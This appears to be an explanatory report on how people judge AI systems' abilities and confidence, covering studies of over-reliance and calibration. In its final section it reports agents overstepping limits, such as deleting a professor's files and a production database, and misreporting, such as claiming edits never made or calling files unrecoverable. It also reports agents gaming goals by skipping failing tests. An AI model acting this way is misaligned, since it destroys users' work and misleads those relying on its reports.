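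On 24 November 2026, the Ohio Supreme Court suspended her from practice indefinitely, partly for the invented cases and partly for neglecting other clients, including a couple who won a $625,000 malpractice judgment against her. The suspension is therefore a poor guide to what a lawyer risks for invented citations alone.

Some courts now state explicitly what filers must check about their citations. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) describes a rule change that requires filers to verify that their authorities "exist and are accurately cited". Lawyers largely had this duty already, but people without legal training may not have known about it.

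Rule 11 also applies to people who represent themselves, and they account for most of the US cases in Charlotin's database. They have more excuse than lawyers for mistaking a chatbot for a legal search engine, and checking citations is harder for them. Liu and colleagues point out that many decisions are available only through paid databases, and that the guides courts give to people without lawyers do not mention invented citations. Someone who follows such a guide carefully may learn of the problem only when the other side reports that the cases they cited cannot be found.

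## How do people judge what a system can do from what they have seen?

Most users have to judge what a system will do next from what they have already seen it do. The Washington lawyer who ignored a warning to check his citations, for example, said he had never had a problem with the product. People also apply these judgments to other kinds of tasks. A student who watches a chatbot solve a hard physics problem will probably trust it to add up her expenses, although she has never seen it do that.

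### Why the inference works for people

The student's inference would be sound if it were about a person. Solving physics problems involves arithmetic, and people learn arithmetic first, so almost everyone who can do the physics can add. *Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2024) describes the general pattern, in which each person has a level of ability, each task has a level of difficulty, and the chance of success rises with ability and falls with difficulty. If this holds, success on a hard task is strong evidence of high ability and failure on an easy one is strong evidence of low ability, so an observer can learn a lot from one or two results.

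People can misjudge a language model by assuming that the tasks they find hard are the ones it will get wrong. Dreyfuss and Raux gave 414 school mathematics problems to people and to ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. ChatGPT got 82% right and people got 67%, but whether ChatGPT solved a problem had no clear relationship to how many people had failed it.

They then paid other participants to predict how ChatGPT or a randomly chosen person would do on these problems. When the share of people who had failed a problem was ten percentage points higher, the predicted chance of success was about 6.5 points lower for a person and 3.2 points lower for ChatGPT. Participants allowed for some difference between the two, but they still relied on how hard a problem was for people when predicting ChatGPT's performance, even though it was little help.

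People may also expect AI to perform more consistently across subjects than it does. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), Kelly, Kumar and colleagues asked 203 people to answer sets of 12 trivia questions on art history, video games, cities and mathematics, and to estimate how another person or an AI system had done. Participants who received no feedback expected the AI to beat their own score by 3.0 questions, and another person to beat it by 0.8. Participants also expected an AI's performance to vary less across types of problem than a person's. Someone who expects this has even more reason to assume that an AI that succeeds in one subject will succeed in others.

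### How an abler model can do worse in use

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, show how such inferences can make a better model perform worse in practice. Researchers usually test a model on a fixed set of questions, and its score is

Σ p(x) · t(x, f(x))

Here x is a question, f is the model and f(x) is its answer. t(x, f(x)) is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is not, and p(x) is question x's share of the test. The sum over all questions is the proportion of the test that the model gets right.

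In everyday use, people choose which questions to hand over. Vafa and colleagues therefore replace p(x) with h(x|f), the share that question x makes up of everything people give to model f:

Σ h(x|f) · t(x, f(x))

Unlike p(x), h(x|f) can differ between models, because people give each model the questions they think it can answer. A person's belief that model f will answer x correctly is b(x|f), a number between 0 and 1. A person might, for example, give the model every question for which b(x|f) exceeds 0.9. After she sees the model answer another question, x′, her belief becomes b(x|x′, f). The researchers call this the human generalization function because it describes how people generalize from an answer they have seen to one they have not.

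Their example compares two models. Model 1 answers every arithmetic question correctly and gets everything else wrong. Model 2 can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which students normally learn first. After trying Model 1, a user correctly concludes that it can do only arithmetic. After trying Model 2, she concludes that it can do all mathematics and uses it equally for all three subjects.

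| | Score on a test with equal shares of all three subjects | What the user hands over | Score in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 33% | Arithmetic only | 100% |
| Model 2 | 67% | Equal shares of all three subjects | 67% |

If a stronger model correctly answers every question that a weaker model does, it can't score lower on any fixed test. Vafa and colleagues prove that it can score lower when people choose which questions to ask each model, provided that the stronger model gets something wrong and the weaker one gets something right. The proof uses the worst case, in which people ask the stronger model only a question it fails, so it shows that a reversal is possible but not that it is common.

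A lower score in use doesn't always mean a worse result for the user, either. Suppose she has 100 questions in each of three subjects. Model 1 answers 100 correctly, and she does the other 200 herself. Model 2 answers 200 correctly and 100 incorrectly. If a wrong answer harms her exactly as much as a right one helps her, and the questions she does herself count as neither, the two models are equally useful to her. Model 2 is worse only if a wrong answer harms her more than a right one helps, as it would in a tax return that nobody checks.

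### What people infer from one answer

Vafa and colleagues collected 18,972 judgments in an online survey to find out how people generalize. They drew 16,347 questions from 79 tasks in two standard benchmarks, covering subjects such as law, chemistry and logic puzzles. Each respondent estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise the estimate.

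For most randomly chosen pairs, people did not change their estimates. A correct answer about a television sitcom, for example, is little evidence of skill at arithmetic. The researchers therefore trained a small language model, BERT, to predict which pairs would change people's minds, and used more of those pairs as the survey went on. By BERT's estimates for random pairs, a wrong answer had a 46% chance of changing someone's belief about the next question, and a right answer had a 32% chance. Some respondents explained their reasoning, including one who wrote, "This question is just math, it should know".

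The researchers then compared BERT's estimates of people's beliefs with the answers of eight models. A belief scored well if it was high for a question the model got right or low for one it got wrong. The researchers varied how much wrong answers counted. If a wrong answer does α times as much harm as a right answer does good, a person should give the model a question only when her belief that it will answer correctly exceeds α/(1 + α). That threshold is 50% when the two matter equally and 99% when a wrong answer matters 99 times as much.

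At the 50% threshold, people's beliefs fitted GPT-4 best, with a score of 0.569, and Alpaca, a much smaller model, worst, with 0.466. At the 99% threshold, they fitted Alpaca (0.392) better than GPT-4 (0.379). The researchers conclude that larger models can give people false confidence when mistakes have serious consequences.

The reversal is small and appears only at very high stakes, since GPT-4 still had the best score at the 90% threshold. At 99%, the score depends almost entirely on how much people doubted the model on questions it got wrong. Scores of 0.379 and 0.392 imply that people gave both models slightly more than a 60% chance of being right on such questions. People could hardly foresee the errors of any of the eight models, which may be the more striking result.

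The method also partly explains why the larger models did worse. The only information about a model that BERT uses is whether the one answer people saw was right. A model that is right more often therefore raises people's confidence more often, including on questions it gets wrong. It will look worse on this measure unless it fails where people expect it to. Regular users have seen far more than one answer and might judge a model better.

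In a smaller comparison, Vafa and colleagues tested whether people generalize better about other people than about language models. Respondents saw answers to chemistry and logic questions without knowing whether a person or a model had given them. Their confidence matched later performance better when the answers came from people. Because the source was hidden, this difference reflects habits of generalizing that suit people better than models, not respondents' opinions of AI.

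### How uneven current models are

All eight models are now several generations old, and nobody seems to have repeated the survey with current ones. Whether the problem persists depends partly on whether models still fail at things that people find easy. They now fail much less often on written questions of this kind. SimpleBench, a set of more than 200 trick questions and everyday reasoning problems, was built to show that ordinary people could still beat the best models, and nine people averaged 83.7% on it. The claim that people outscore every model is now crossed out on the benchmark's website.

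*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), which Google published in November, provides the best recent evidence on easy tasks. The test has 544 prompts in groups of four close variants. In one prompt, the system must look at a picture of coffee mugs and count those at the front with no steam rising from them. In another, it must name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

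The five best of the 18 models tested gave the right answer on 96–98% of single tries. Their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and variants. Random errors would explain part of this fall, because a model with a random 3% error rate would get four tries in a row right only 0.97⁴, or 89%, of the time. Other models were much less consistent. The least reliable was right at least once in nearly every group of tries but consistently right in only about 19% of them, so one success was poor evidence that its next try would succeed.

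Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and giving models more time to reason helped far less with pictures than with text. A user who has seen a model write a flawless legal summary could easily misjudge its ability to count the people in a photograph. These figures do not describe easy tasks in general, because the researchers kept a starting prompt only if at least one of five models had failed it in four tries and such a failure would look absurd to a person.

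Even rewording a question can change whether a model answers it correctly. In *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026), four small or older models answered about 400 questions, each in seven equivalent wordings. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and question set, correctness changed more often when a question was reworded than when it was repeated in the same words. On one set, the correctness of Qwen-3 8B's answers differed 6.6% of the time when the wording stayed the same and 17.2% when it changed. People would rarely think to reword a question that a friend had already answered.

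### Do people react more strongly to easy mistakes?

If people judge AI as they judge each other, an error on an easy task should damage their trust more than an error on a hard one. Dreyfuss and Raux found something like this with Dewey, a chatbot that answers questions about parenting. They showed current and expecting parents real conversations in which Dewey misunderstood the question. Some errors were understandable, similar to telling a parent where to install a car seat when she had asked which brand to buy. Others were stranger, similar to answering the same question with advice about baby food. Other parents had rated both kinds of answer equally useless.

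Afterwards, 49% of those who saw the understandable errors chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 39% of those who saw the strange ones. Only 3.3% of the first group (about 15 people) and 1.3% of the second (about 6) went on to use it. Most of Dewey's answers were very useful, so the strange errors put people off a good tool. The habit that leads people to trust a model too much after it succeeds at a hard task can also make them trust it too little after it makes a silly mistake.

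In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) expected the same pattern but found a weaker effect. In their study, 577 US adults watched an AI tool try to draw ten diagrams from written instructions. The researchers made it fail on one, three or five of the diagrams, either the simplest or the most complex. Participants then bid to use the tool on new diagrams, earning 50 cents for each success.

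Average bids fell from 27 cents after one error to 24 after three and 21 after five. Bids averaged 23 cents after errors on simple diagrams and 25 cents after errors on complex ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Some other results fit the prediction. Errors on simple diagrams did more to lower participants' ratings of how well AI would perform for them. After five errors, participants who rarely or never followed news and stories about AI bid less if the errors had been on simple diagrams.

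The researchers suggest that people don't mind a strange pattern of ability if they can see it clearly. People easily rely on calculators, for example, which are superhuman at arithmetic and useless at everything else. Participants in the experiment could easily spot the pattern because the errors clustered at one end of the complexity range, whereas a chatbot's errors rarely cluster so neatly.

The result is compatible with the idea that people interpret AI errors as they would human ones. Given the margin of error, simple mistakes could have lowered bids by about three cents more than complex ones, roughly the effect of two additional errors. The comparison also used average bids across all the new diagrams. Someone who learned that the tool failed on simple diagrams might have bid less for those and more for complex ones, leaving her average unchanged. Average bids therefore can't show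 which tasks people hand over, which is what Vafa and colleagues' account concerns.

Dreyfuss and Raux tested which tasks people hand over to an AI. Participants chose between an AI and a person 60 times, and learned after each choice whether the one they picked had succeeded. The AI solved 66% of the problems whether they were easy or hard for people, while people solved 78% of the easy ones and 23% of the hard ones, so the best policy was to use the AI only for the hard problems. When the AI had a name and appeared to type its answers, 34% of participants ended up giving it both easy and hard problems, compared with 15% when the researchers presented it as a "black box".

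Each group had fewer than 60 people, so these percentages are imprecise. Dreyfuss and Raux's theory also implies that people who judge how hard a task is for AI entirely by how hard it is for humans will never settle on dividing the work. But 55% of the participants who saw the human-like version divided it correctly, so many of them must have learned the pattern from the results.

### Weak spots that users cannot see

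Without such clear feedback, a user may know how good a model is on average but not where it is weak. In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, Gans (2026) uses a bridge to show how an average can mislead her. The pylons represent tasks that the model can do, and the planks between them sag more the longer the span. Half the spans are 2 metres long and half are 8 metres, so the average is 5 metres. But a walker covers 20% of the distance on short spans and 80% on long ones, so the span under the walker's feet averages 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. Someone who can safely cross only spans of up to 6 metres would be reassured by the 5-metre average, even though most of the walk is on spans too long for them.

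In Gans's full model, pylons are placed at random, averaging λ per unit of distance. The average gap is 1/λ, but a randomly chosen task falls in a gap that averages 2/λ, because long gaps take up more of the bridge. Gans measures error by the variance of the true answer around the AI's best guess. For a random task this averages 1/(3λ), twice what the average gap would suggest. If q is the highest variance at which the AI is worth using, someone who can't see the gaps should use it only when q is at least 1/(3λ). Someone who can see the gaps benefits from even a poor AI by using it only close to the pylons.

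In this analogy, better models have more pylons. Doubling the number of pylons would shorten the 2-metre and 8-metre spans to 1 and 4 metres, which is safer, but the walker would still cover 80% of the distance on the longer spans. Gans suggests this is why surprising failures continue while benchmark scores improve.

The calculation assumes that people's tasks are spread evenly across subjects. In practice, people often ask about popular subjects, which training data covers well, so they may encounter poorly covered subjects less often than the calculation implies. They would then be most at risk when they turn to an unusual subject after building up trust on common ones. GPT-4o, for example, invented references at a higher rate for less familiar disorders.

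A user could try to find the gaps by asking the model whether it can do a task. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, found that every model they tested overestimated its chances of success. Most could distinguish tasks they would complete from tasks they would fail better than chance, so their predictions were not worthless. But several leading models became more overconfident as they worked through tasks with many steps. (Whether the wording of an individual answer gives a better indication is a separate question.)

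### Relying too much, with and without a false belief

Overestimating a model's ability also affects how carefully people work with it. In *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, Qi and Wang (2026) analyse a worker with limited time who must decide how much to spend on each project. If she judges the AI accurately, a larger model always improves her total output, because she can take on more projects without neglecting any. If she overrates the AI, she may cut her effort so far that a larger model lowers her output.

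Suppose, using invented figures, that an analyst has 40 hours a week and spends four on each AI-drafted report. She finishes ten, and nine are sound. Her firm then buys a better model, and she decides two hours per report is enough. She now finishes 20 reports, but only eight are sound. At three hours each, she could have finished 13 reports, 11 of them sound.

Underrating the AI is less harmful in this analysis. The worker spends more time than necessary on each project, so her output rises more slowly as models improve, but it still rises. Qi and Wang derive these results from assumptions about how effort and AI ability combine, so the results show how a better model could do harm but not how often this happens.

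People can also delegate too much to a system when they know exactly how good it is. In Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi's *Delegation and Verification under AI* (2026), a worker chooses whether to do a task herself, give it to an AI, or give it to the AI and check the result. In the paper's standard example, she succeeds 75% of the time and the AI succeeds 65% of the time. She gains 8 points from a success and loses 6 from a failure, while her employer gains 14 or loses 12.

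Suppose that doing the task by hand takes effort she values at 2.5 points. If she gives it to the AI and doesn't check the result, she saves that effort, but the chance of success drops by ten percentage points, so she loses 0.1 × (8 + 6) = 1.4 points on average. Her net gain is 1.1 points. Her employer loses 0.1 × (14 + 12) = 2.6 points on average and gains only 0.75 from her saved effort, which it values at 30% of what she does. The employer is 1.85 points worse off, even though she has made no mistake about the AI.

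Checking could make both of them better off. If she caught half of the AI's errors and redid those tasks, the success rate would rise to 0.65 + 0.35 × 0.5 × 0.75, or 78%, which is higher than she manages alone. After subtracting the effort of redoing the tasks, she would gain 1.4 points, so she will check only if the effort of checking amounts to less than that. A slower checker will reasonably skip it. Huang and colleagues show that small differences in people's ability to check can switch them from doing all of their tasks by hand to delegating all of them.

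People who rely on a system without checking it have not necessarily misjudged it. Qi and Wang's analyst would take more care if she learned the model's true error rate. Huang and colleagues' worker already knows the error rate, and would start checking only if checking became easier or errors had worse consequences for her.

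## Can people tell from an answer how likely it is to be right?

A user who can't predict where a chatbot will fail might still hope it will sound unsure when it is likely to be wrong. This often works with people. Pulford, Colman and colleagues (2018), in *The Persuasive Power of Knowledge*, tested the confidence heuristic, in which speakers express about as much confidence as their knowledge supports and listeners who share their goal defer to whoever sounds surer. In one experiment, 28 pairs of students tried to pick a suspect from nine photographs. On most trials, one student had a good likeness of the suspect and the other had a poor one, and neither could see the other's. The better-informed student tended to be more confident and to persuade the other.

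Goupil, Ponsot and colleagues (2021) found in *Listeners’ perceptions of the certainty and honesty of a speaker* that listeners also judge certainty from the sound of a voice. But Pulford and colleagues found similar effects when pairs talked face to face and when they used instant messaging, so written words seem to be enough to convey confidence. The heuristic of trusting confident speakers works well only if their confidence matches their knowledge, which may not be true of a chatbot's wording.

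### Why the wording can sound too sure

A language model calculates a probability for each possible next piece of text. If a question has four options, researchers can see the probabilities the model gives to the letters A to D. If it gives C 46% and each of the others less, the chatbot will probably answer "C" and explain why C is correct, but the user won't see the 46%.

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) suggest two reasons why a model's explanation may express more confidence than the model has in its answer. The first is that developers train models on people's preferences between answers, and people tend to prefer long, detailed explanations. The second is that models generate each piece of text based on what came before, so once a model has answered "C", the most likely continuation is an argument for C. *Large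 Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) fits the second reason. Models gave answers higher confidence when they were presented as the model's own rather than the user's, largely regardless of whether the answers were right.

Hedges such as "I think" or "it is likely" are only a rough guide to how likely an answer is to be right. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) told 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to hedge when uncertain. They estimated the confidence behind each sentence by asking the question again several times and counting how often the new answers contradicted that sentence. A model could pass their test by using "perhaps" consistently, even if it used the word differently from people.

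For most models, the average confidence behind different phrases was bunched closely together, and the confidence behind any one phrase changed between tasks. Models ranked the phrases in a fairly stable order, but partly because the researchers had included sentences with no hedge. Without those, the rank correlation between tasks fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. So a reader may learn something from whether a model hedged at all, but not much from whether it wrote "probably" or "I think".

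### Calibration error and discrimination

Calibration is agreement between confidence and the actual rate of being right. To measure calibration error, researchers sort answers into groups by confidence and compare each group's average confidence with its accuracy:

Calibration error = Σ (n_b / N) · |c_b − a_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in group b, N is the total number of answers, c_b is the group's average confidence and a_b is the share of its answers that were right. Suppose a user rates ten answers 90% likely to be right and six are, a gap of 30 points. She rates another ten 60% likely and five are right, a gap of 10 points. Each group contains half the answers, so her calibration error is the average of the two gaps, 20 points. The measure ignores direction, so someone who was too doubtful by the same amounts would get the same score.

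Discrimination is the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure, called AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The user in the example saw 11 right answers and 9 wrong ones, which makes 99 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has the higher rating in 30 pairs, the wrong answer in 20, and the other 49 are ties. Counting each tie as half, her score is 54.5 ÷ 99, or 0.55.

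If she had rated all 20 answers 55% likely, her calibration error would have been zero, because 11 of 20 is 55%. But her discrimination would have been 0.5, because every answer would have had the same rating. Conversely, one system in *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026) had a discrimination score of 0.81 but a calibration error of 33 points. Someone with time to check only a few answers needs good discrimination to choose which ones to check.

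Models' own confidence signals typically score between 0.70 and 0.85 on factual questions, according to *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026). In a simulation with a score of 0.71, withholding doubtful answers to cut the error rate from 25% to 5% also withheld 52% of the correct answers.

### What people learned from explanations

Steyvers and colleagues compared the probabilities that models assigned to their own answers with people's judgments of those answers. They showed 301 people in the United States 40 questions each, with a model's answer and explanation, and asked them to estimate the chance that each answer was right. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions on subjects such as physics and world history, and GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions.

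For the multiple-choice questions, the researchers measured the model's confidence by the probabilities it gave to the four answer letters. For the trivia questions, they showed the model its own answer, asked whether it was true or false, and used the probability it gave to "true". Participants did not see these numbers.

| | Model's own probability | People, default explanations | People, wording matched to the model's probability |
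|---|---|---|---|
| **Calibration error (points)** | | | |
| GPT-3.5 | 10.4 | 26.4 | 15.0 |
| PaLM 2 | 15.4 | 29.1 | 22.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.1 | 16.5 | 11.1 |
| **Discrimination** | | | |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.69 |

When people read the models' default explanations, they were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, and much worse than the models' own probabilities. The calibration gap was 16 points for GPT-3.5 and 14 for PaLM 2, mostly because people were too confident. For GPT-4o mini it was only about 2 points.

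The choice of questions may have exaggerated people's overconfidence. The researchers wanted questions from the whole range of model confidence, so they included an unusually large share of hard ones. GPT-4o mini answered 85% of the original 5,000 trivia questions correctly but only 63% of those in the experiment. A participant who expected its usual accuracy would have looked overconfident. The choice of questions doesn't explain why people were poor at telling right answers from wrong ones, since expecting higher accuracy overall would not stop them from rating right answers above wrong ones.

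### Length and matched wording

In a second experiment, the researchers had the models write explanations at three lengths and describe themselves in each as "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure". For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34, while the briefest gave only the answer and how sure the model was.

People were more confident in answers that expressed more certainty, as the confidence heuristic would predict. Longer answers also made them more confident, but didn't help them spot errors. Their discrimination, or ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the briefest answers.

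The last column of the table shows the results when the wording matched the model's probability. Participants had seen the three wordings regardless of how confident the model was, so the researchers simulated this condition afterwards by keeping only the ratings where the wording fit the probability. For GPT-3.5, they treated "not sure" as a match for probabilities up to 65%, "somewhat sure" for those up to 75%, and "sure" for anything higher.

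The researchers chose these cut-offs because they gave the best results on the same data, which makes the figures look better than they should. Averaged over all the cut-offs tried for GPT-3.5, the calibration error was 20 points and discrimination was 0.65. Both are still better than with default explanations, so the improvement doesn't depend on choosing the best cut-offs.

Matched wording didn't help participants answer the multiple-choice questions themselves. They usually knew too little to replace a doubtful answer with a better one. When they overruled the model, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of those questions. Outside an experiment, a user who noticed the doubt could look the answer up.

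The results also may not apply to experts, because participants lacked the knowledge that lets experts judge an explanation by its content. People who merely rated themselves as more knowledgeable did not judge GPT-3.5's answers measurably better.

### Newer models

All three of these models are old, and nobody seems to have repeated the full comparison with 2026 models. Recent studies have instead asked models to state their confidence as a number. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 200 four-option questions. They scored each model by the average squared difference between its stated probability and the result, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong answer as 0. Lower scores are better, and guessing at random while always stating 25% would score 0.1875 on average.

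Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access (0.105). Five models scored worse than guessing, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367. Nearly all of Flash-Lite's stated probabilities were close to 25% or above 80%. A user who learned to rely on one model's probabilities could therefore be badly misled by another's, even if both models came from the same company.

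Later models also differ in how well their stated confidence matches their accuracy. In *Frontier models need only one text* (2026), models tried to name the author of a piece of writing. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 tended to state less confidence than their accuracy justified, and fewer than 0.5% of their answers named the wrong person with a stated confidence of 80% or more. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash stated 43% confidence on average but was right 5% of the time.

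*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) examined wrong answers from models made by six laboratories. Of the wrong answers that came with a stated confidence, 72% had a confidence of at least 80 out of 100 under the original scoring. This share fell to about half after a provisional review of the scoring.

A model's stated confidence can even be higher when its answer is more likely to be wrong. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) asked people and models to tell real legal evidence from synthetic. GPT-5.1 was right 65% of the time when it rated its confidence 5 out of 7, but only 29% when it rated it 7. Yet three of the four models ordered the items correctly 75–81% of the time, compared with 69% for people. As in the older experiments, the models had useful information that their stated confidence did not convey.

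As models become more accurate, the calibration gap could narrow without users getting any better at spotting the remaining errors.

### Which cues people respond to

Chatbots rarely state their confidence unless someone asks, so users mostly have to judge answers that don't mention it. People appear to treat these answers as very reliable. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) cite evidence in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* that people rely on them even more than on answers that express certainty. In their own study of five languages, GPT-4o was wrong in about 15% of the answers it expressed with strong certainty, ranging from 11% in English to 18% in Mandarin.

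The same hedge can also have different effects in different languages. GPT-4o hedged most in Japanese, whose speakers commonly soften what they say, but bilingual participants were more likely to rely on a hedged answer in Japanese than on its English counterpart. Hedges that a developer tunes for English speakers may therefore not work in other languages.

Explanations from newer models still persuade people of wrong answers. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people two-option factual questions with answers from a fictional assistant. Adding an explanation raised agreement with right answers from 67% to 78%, and with wrong ones from 78% to 83%. Agreement with wrong answers started higher because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong. Adding links to real, relevant sources lowered agreement with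 wrong answers.

Contradictions in an explanation also helped people notice wrong answers. One explanation claimed that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, which is about half. When a wrong answer came with a contradictory explanation, 70% of participants agreed with it, compared with 83% when the explanation was consistent. Most participants therefore accepted the wrong answer even when the explanation contradicted itself and was short enough to check easily. Only three of the twelve wrong explanations contained contradictions.

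Showing the model's reasoning may not solve the problem. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested high-school graduates on whether they would accept answers to difficult science and mathematics problems. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants who saw only the answer accepted 61% of the right answers and about 53% of the wrong ones. Those who also saw the full reasoning text from DeepSeek R1 accepted 76% of the right answers and about 55% of the wrong ones. Those who saw arguments for and against the answer accepted about 47% of the wrong answers, but each group had only 25 people, so that decrease could be due to chance.

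Conversation can have a larger effect than a single explanation. In the experiment with feedback by Jones and colleagues, the last conversation covered a question the participant had been unsure about, and the assistant always argued for the answer the participant had not chosen. Participants' average confidence rose from 21% to 76%, while their accuracy went from 51% to 47%. The assistant was no more persuasive when it argued for the correct answer. The researchers had told it to persuade, so ordinary chatbots may have a smaller effect.

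Explicit signs of uncertainty don't always make people more careful. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), marking uncertainty word by word increased agreement with the AI without helping people detect errors. Showing it for the answer as a whole lowered people's confidence in their own final answers. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found that explanation style had no substantial effect on how well people's confidence matched their accuracy.

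An AI's apparent certainty can also affect how people judge themselves. In *Beyond the Steeper Curve*, Koch (2026) reviews an experiment in which people's confidence in their own judgments moved towards the confidence an AI expressed, and stayed there after the AI was gone. Koch also describes a study in which people who solved logic problems with a language model scored about three points above a comparison baseline, but overestimated their scores by about four points.

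## What do people expect of an agent that acts for them?

A user who doubts a chatbot's answer can decide not to act on it, but an agent may have sent the email or deleted the file before its user sees what it decided. Suppose a woman tells an agent to clear out her inbox. She doesn't say which messages matter, whether to archive or delete the rest, or whether to answer the colleague who has written three times, so the agent has to decide. She could come back to the empty inbox she asked for and still be furious about the agent's choices.

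People have expectations about how an agent acts as well as what it achieves. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, use the term "agentic delegation failure" when an agent departs from the user's expectations of how it should carry out a task. They consider it unavoidable that users leave some decisions to the agent, because people delegate in short, everyday language that doesn't define each step. Delegation is also becoming more common. In an Anthropic analysis they cite, the share of interactions where users delegated a task to Claude Code, the company's coding agent, rose from 27% in January 2025 to 39% that August.

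### Four unstated terms

Most people probably have at least four unstated expectations of an agent. One is that it will stay within the task. A Reddit user quoted by Mittal and colleagues wanted only recommendations about a document, but the agent started rewriting it.

People also expect an agent to ask before it does anything hard to undo and to report truthfully what it did. Another user found that the agent had not updated one of 15 files, although it had reported that it had. WildChat's chatbot also claimed actions it had not taken, but an agent's false report is harder to spot because the agent can do the work and usually does it.

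People expect an agent to stop when it is stuck. One user complained that an agent apologised 64 times and tried to stop itself 294 times.

It is hard to say exactly when an agent should ask, because an agent that asks about everything saves its user no work. The computer scientist Eric Horvitz argued in 1999 that automated systems should weigh the expected cost of acting against that of deferring to the user. In its simplest form, this means asking when

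p · L > c

An agent should ask before acting if pL > c, where p is the chance that the user would object to the action, L is what she loses if it goes ahead anyway, and c is what she loses by being interrupted. As an invented example, suppose there is a 2% chance that she wants to keep a file, and answering a question would take her ten seconds. If the agent would only move the file to the trash, and she could restore it in a minute, the expected loss is about one second, so it should not ask. If it would permanently delete a report that took her 20 hours to write, the expected loss is 24 minutes, so it should ask. The agent has to estimate all three quantities, and they differ from person to person.

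### The professor's lecture notes

In early November 2026, William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to update the page numbers in an old set of lecture notes, then left it running unattended while he went to lunch. He evidently assumed that the task put none of his other files at risk.

Baude came back to a message from Claude, which PC Format's *„Masz prawo być zły”* (2026) prints in Polish translation. Claude said it had accidentally deleted the final version of his autumn syllabus and a set of class notes from 2023, and that nobody could restore them. It also said that a check of the pages had found one wrong citation, but that it had not edited the notes. Baude posted that Claude had deleted "a year of con law lecture notes and my current syllabus".

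He recovered the files through Dropbox, a storage service that keeps earlier versions. The agent had broken two of the four terms, by going outside the task and by deleting files without asking. It disclosed the deletion but wrongly told him the files were gone for good. A user who believed that claim might not have looked in Dropbox.

Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* quotes a later message that included the words "I deleted your files through my own carelessness". This explains little, because the model generated it after the event, as it would any other answer. Cross (2026), in *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes*, notes that the model and the interface are not public. The cause could have been a misread instruction, a fault in the file tools or overly broad permissions.

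One deletion can't show that Baude's trust was misplaced, since he may have been unlucky. No published figure seems to establish how often agents destroy unrelated files.

Alexey Grigorev, who runs an online course community, knew which check to make but skipped it. He was using Claude Code on a new website's servers, which he managed with a program called Terraform. Terraform can first list what it would create or destroy, then make those changes. In a post quoted in dsr12's *I dropped our production database and now pay 10% more for AWS* (2026), Grigorev says he let the agent run both steps instead of reviewing the list himself.

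A setup mistake on Grigorev's new laptop caused the automation to misidentify what was safe to delete, so it erased the live system instead of just the duplicates (Fortune, 2026). It also deleted the backups, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Assistant Accidentally Deletes 2.5 Years of Website Data* (2026). Grigorev had left both the work and the checking to the agent. In Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, he says he found the incident embarrassing because he teaches Terraform.

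### What users complain about

Mittal and colleagues looked for such failures in 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities, written between January 2025 and June 2026. They excluded general complaints and cases where an agent couldn't do the task. They built a list of failure types from posts they had read, used a language model to suggest types they had missed, and then used GPT-5.1 to label the whole collection. This labeling produced 6,623 instances of failure in 4,367 posts, which they sorted into 23 types in seven groups.

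| Group | Examples | Share of instances |
|---|---|---|
| Poor use of time and resources | Running on without progress, stopping too early | 29.0% |
| Not following instructions or plans | Ignoring an explicit instruction, departing from an approved plan | 26.8% |
| Misreporting | Reporting actions it never took, misstating which tools it has | 17.3% |
| Misjudging its authority | Working outside the task, taking serious steps without asking | 15.7% |
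| Poor social conduct | Flattery, unjustified confidence | 6.8% |
| Exposing information | Showing one customer's details to another person | 2.5% |
| Gaming the goal | Skipping failing tests instead of fixing the program | 1.9% |

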